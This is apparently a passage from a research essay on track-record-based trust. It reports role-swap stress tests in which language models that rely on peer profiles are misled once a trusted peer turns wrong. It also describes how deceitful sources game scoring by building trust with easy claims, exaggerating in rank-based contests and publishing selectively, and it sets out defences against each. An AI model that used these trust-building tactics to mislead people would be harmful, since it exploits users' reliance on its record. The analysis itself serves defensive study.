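The better a language model uses track records, the more its performance drops when those records are misleading. Zhou and colleagues showed this by repeating their role swap on models that write peer profiles with Epistemic Context Learning. When its trusted peer was suddenly wrong, Gemini 3 Flash lost between 30 and 62.5 percentage points, and more than 40 in half of the eight settings. GPT-5-mini lost between 2.5 and 10.

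The table shows results averaged over the eight settings. The gain is the improvement in accuracy from having profiles rather than no records, measured when the peers behaved as usual.

| Model | Gain from profiles | Loss when roles swap | Share of swaps that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.7 points | 42.0 points | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.6 points | 21.5 points | 31% |
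| GPT-5-mini | 3.3 points | 6.0 points | 55% |

The last column divides the gain by the loss, on the assumption that a swap wouldn't affect a model without records. Profiles help Gemini only if its trusted peer fails in this way on fewer than about a quarter of questions. GPT-5-mini gains less from a good record, but the failure rate at which profiles stop helping it is more than twice as high. The figures are rough because the test sets were small. The swap is also unusually harsh, since the best peer becomes wrong just as a previously very unreliable one becomes right.

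The obvious defence is to add the model's own independent answer. This helped Gemini in the earlier test where every peer was wrong, and it raised accuracy in 11 of 12 such comparisons across three models. But it requires an extra answer for every question, and Gemini still scored at least 20 points lower than it did without peers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted peer may later fail or come under someone else's control, and they leave changing reliability to future research.

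BaRe-Mem, the reliability memory from Feng and colleagues, can ignore all its advisors, but it counts old and new results equally, so its estimates may be slow to reflect a change in an advisor's reliability. In the simplified case with one advisor and no information about the questions, a record like the archive's would give an estimated reliability of 0.78 after the first 100 claims. After 20 more claims at 50% accuracy, the estimate would still be 0.74.

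The experiments don't test changes in reliability, because the share of misleading answers stayed the same throughout each run. The predecessor, Σ-Mem, discounts old results but may do so too quickly. A useful next experiment would change an advisor's reliability partway through a run and measure how many wrong answers the system accepts before it adjusts.

### Sources that respond to being scored

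So far, the sources haven't reacted to the scoring. Once a good record brings influence or money, some of them will.

The simplest strategy for a deceitful source is to build trust with easy claims and then lie about an important one. A website could build up a 95% accuracy record by publishing hundreds of correct dates copied from an encyclopedia. In a log-odds vote, it would then outweigh seven independent sources that are each right 60% of the time. This record is not evidence of honesty, because a deceitful site would also get the dates right. Evidence of honesty comes only from claims on which a deceitful source would have gained by lying.

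One defence is to keep a separate track record for high-stakes claims, but such claims are rare and often take longest to check. Another is to cap the weight of any single source. If no source can multiply the odds by more than 9, six independent sources that are each 60% reliable can together outweigh it. But the cap also discards information from an honest source that is right 99% of the time, whose word should multiply the odds by 99.

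Discounting older claims makes this strategy easier, because the penalty for a false claim fades sooner. With a discount of 0.9, one false claim lowers a source's estimated reliability by 10 points at first, but by only about 1 point after 20 more correct claims. A system could instead lower its trust quickly and restore it slowly. Honest sources that have a run of bad luck would then stay distrusted for longer, and a dishonest source might start again under a new name. Giving new sources little weight makes starting again less attractive, but it also limits the influence of good new sources.

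Contests create a different problem, since the best way to win may be to exaggerate. Suppose 11 people all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all say 70%, they tie, and each has a 1 in 11 chance in a random tie-break. But anyone who says 80% while the others say 70% will win outright if the event happens, which raises that person's chance of winning to 70%. The others can reason the same way and go higher still. Someone who says 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.21 from an honest forecast. The winners of such a contest will include people who exaggerated and got lucky, and their records will make them look skilled.

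Paying people according to their Brier scores, rather than their rank, removes this incentive. If someone believes the chance is $p$ but says $q$, their expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. A contest with a single prize can get the same effect from a lottery. With $N$ people, let person $i$ win with probability

$$\frac{1-S_i+\bar S_{-i}}{N},$$

where $S_i$ is that person's Brier score and $\bar S_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. A lower expected score always means a better chance of winning, so honesty is the best policy. The trouble is that luck then decides most of the result. In a group of 11, someone who scores 0.10 while everyone else scores 0.20 wins only 10% of the time, barely more than the 9% they would get from an equal draw.

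Public reputations can also tempt forecasters to stay close to the crowd. Nash notes that participants in the US survey are anonymous, which reduces the pressure to conform and makes their forecasts more independent. The organizers can still keep a record for each participant, but anonymity removes the public credit for being right, which may be one reason people make an effort.

Selective scoring can make a source with no skill look perfect. Someone could send predictions about ten coin tosses to 1,024 people, giving each person a different sequence. One of them will receive ten correct predictions. Shrinkage doesn't solve this, because even with the Beta(6,4) prior used earlier, that person would estimate the sender's reliability at 80%. A website can do something similar by publishing many forecasts and deleting the failures.

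The best protection is to save every claim when it first appears, before anyone knows the answer, and to score all of them or a random sample. If forecasters can choose their questions, the scorer can also use the group's forecast for any question they skip, so that skipping hard questions doesn't improve their position relative to the group. Both defences require someone other than the source to keep the record. For websites, that means storing copies of pages long before anyone knows which claims will matter, and finding claims the site made under other names.
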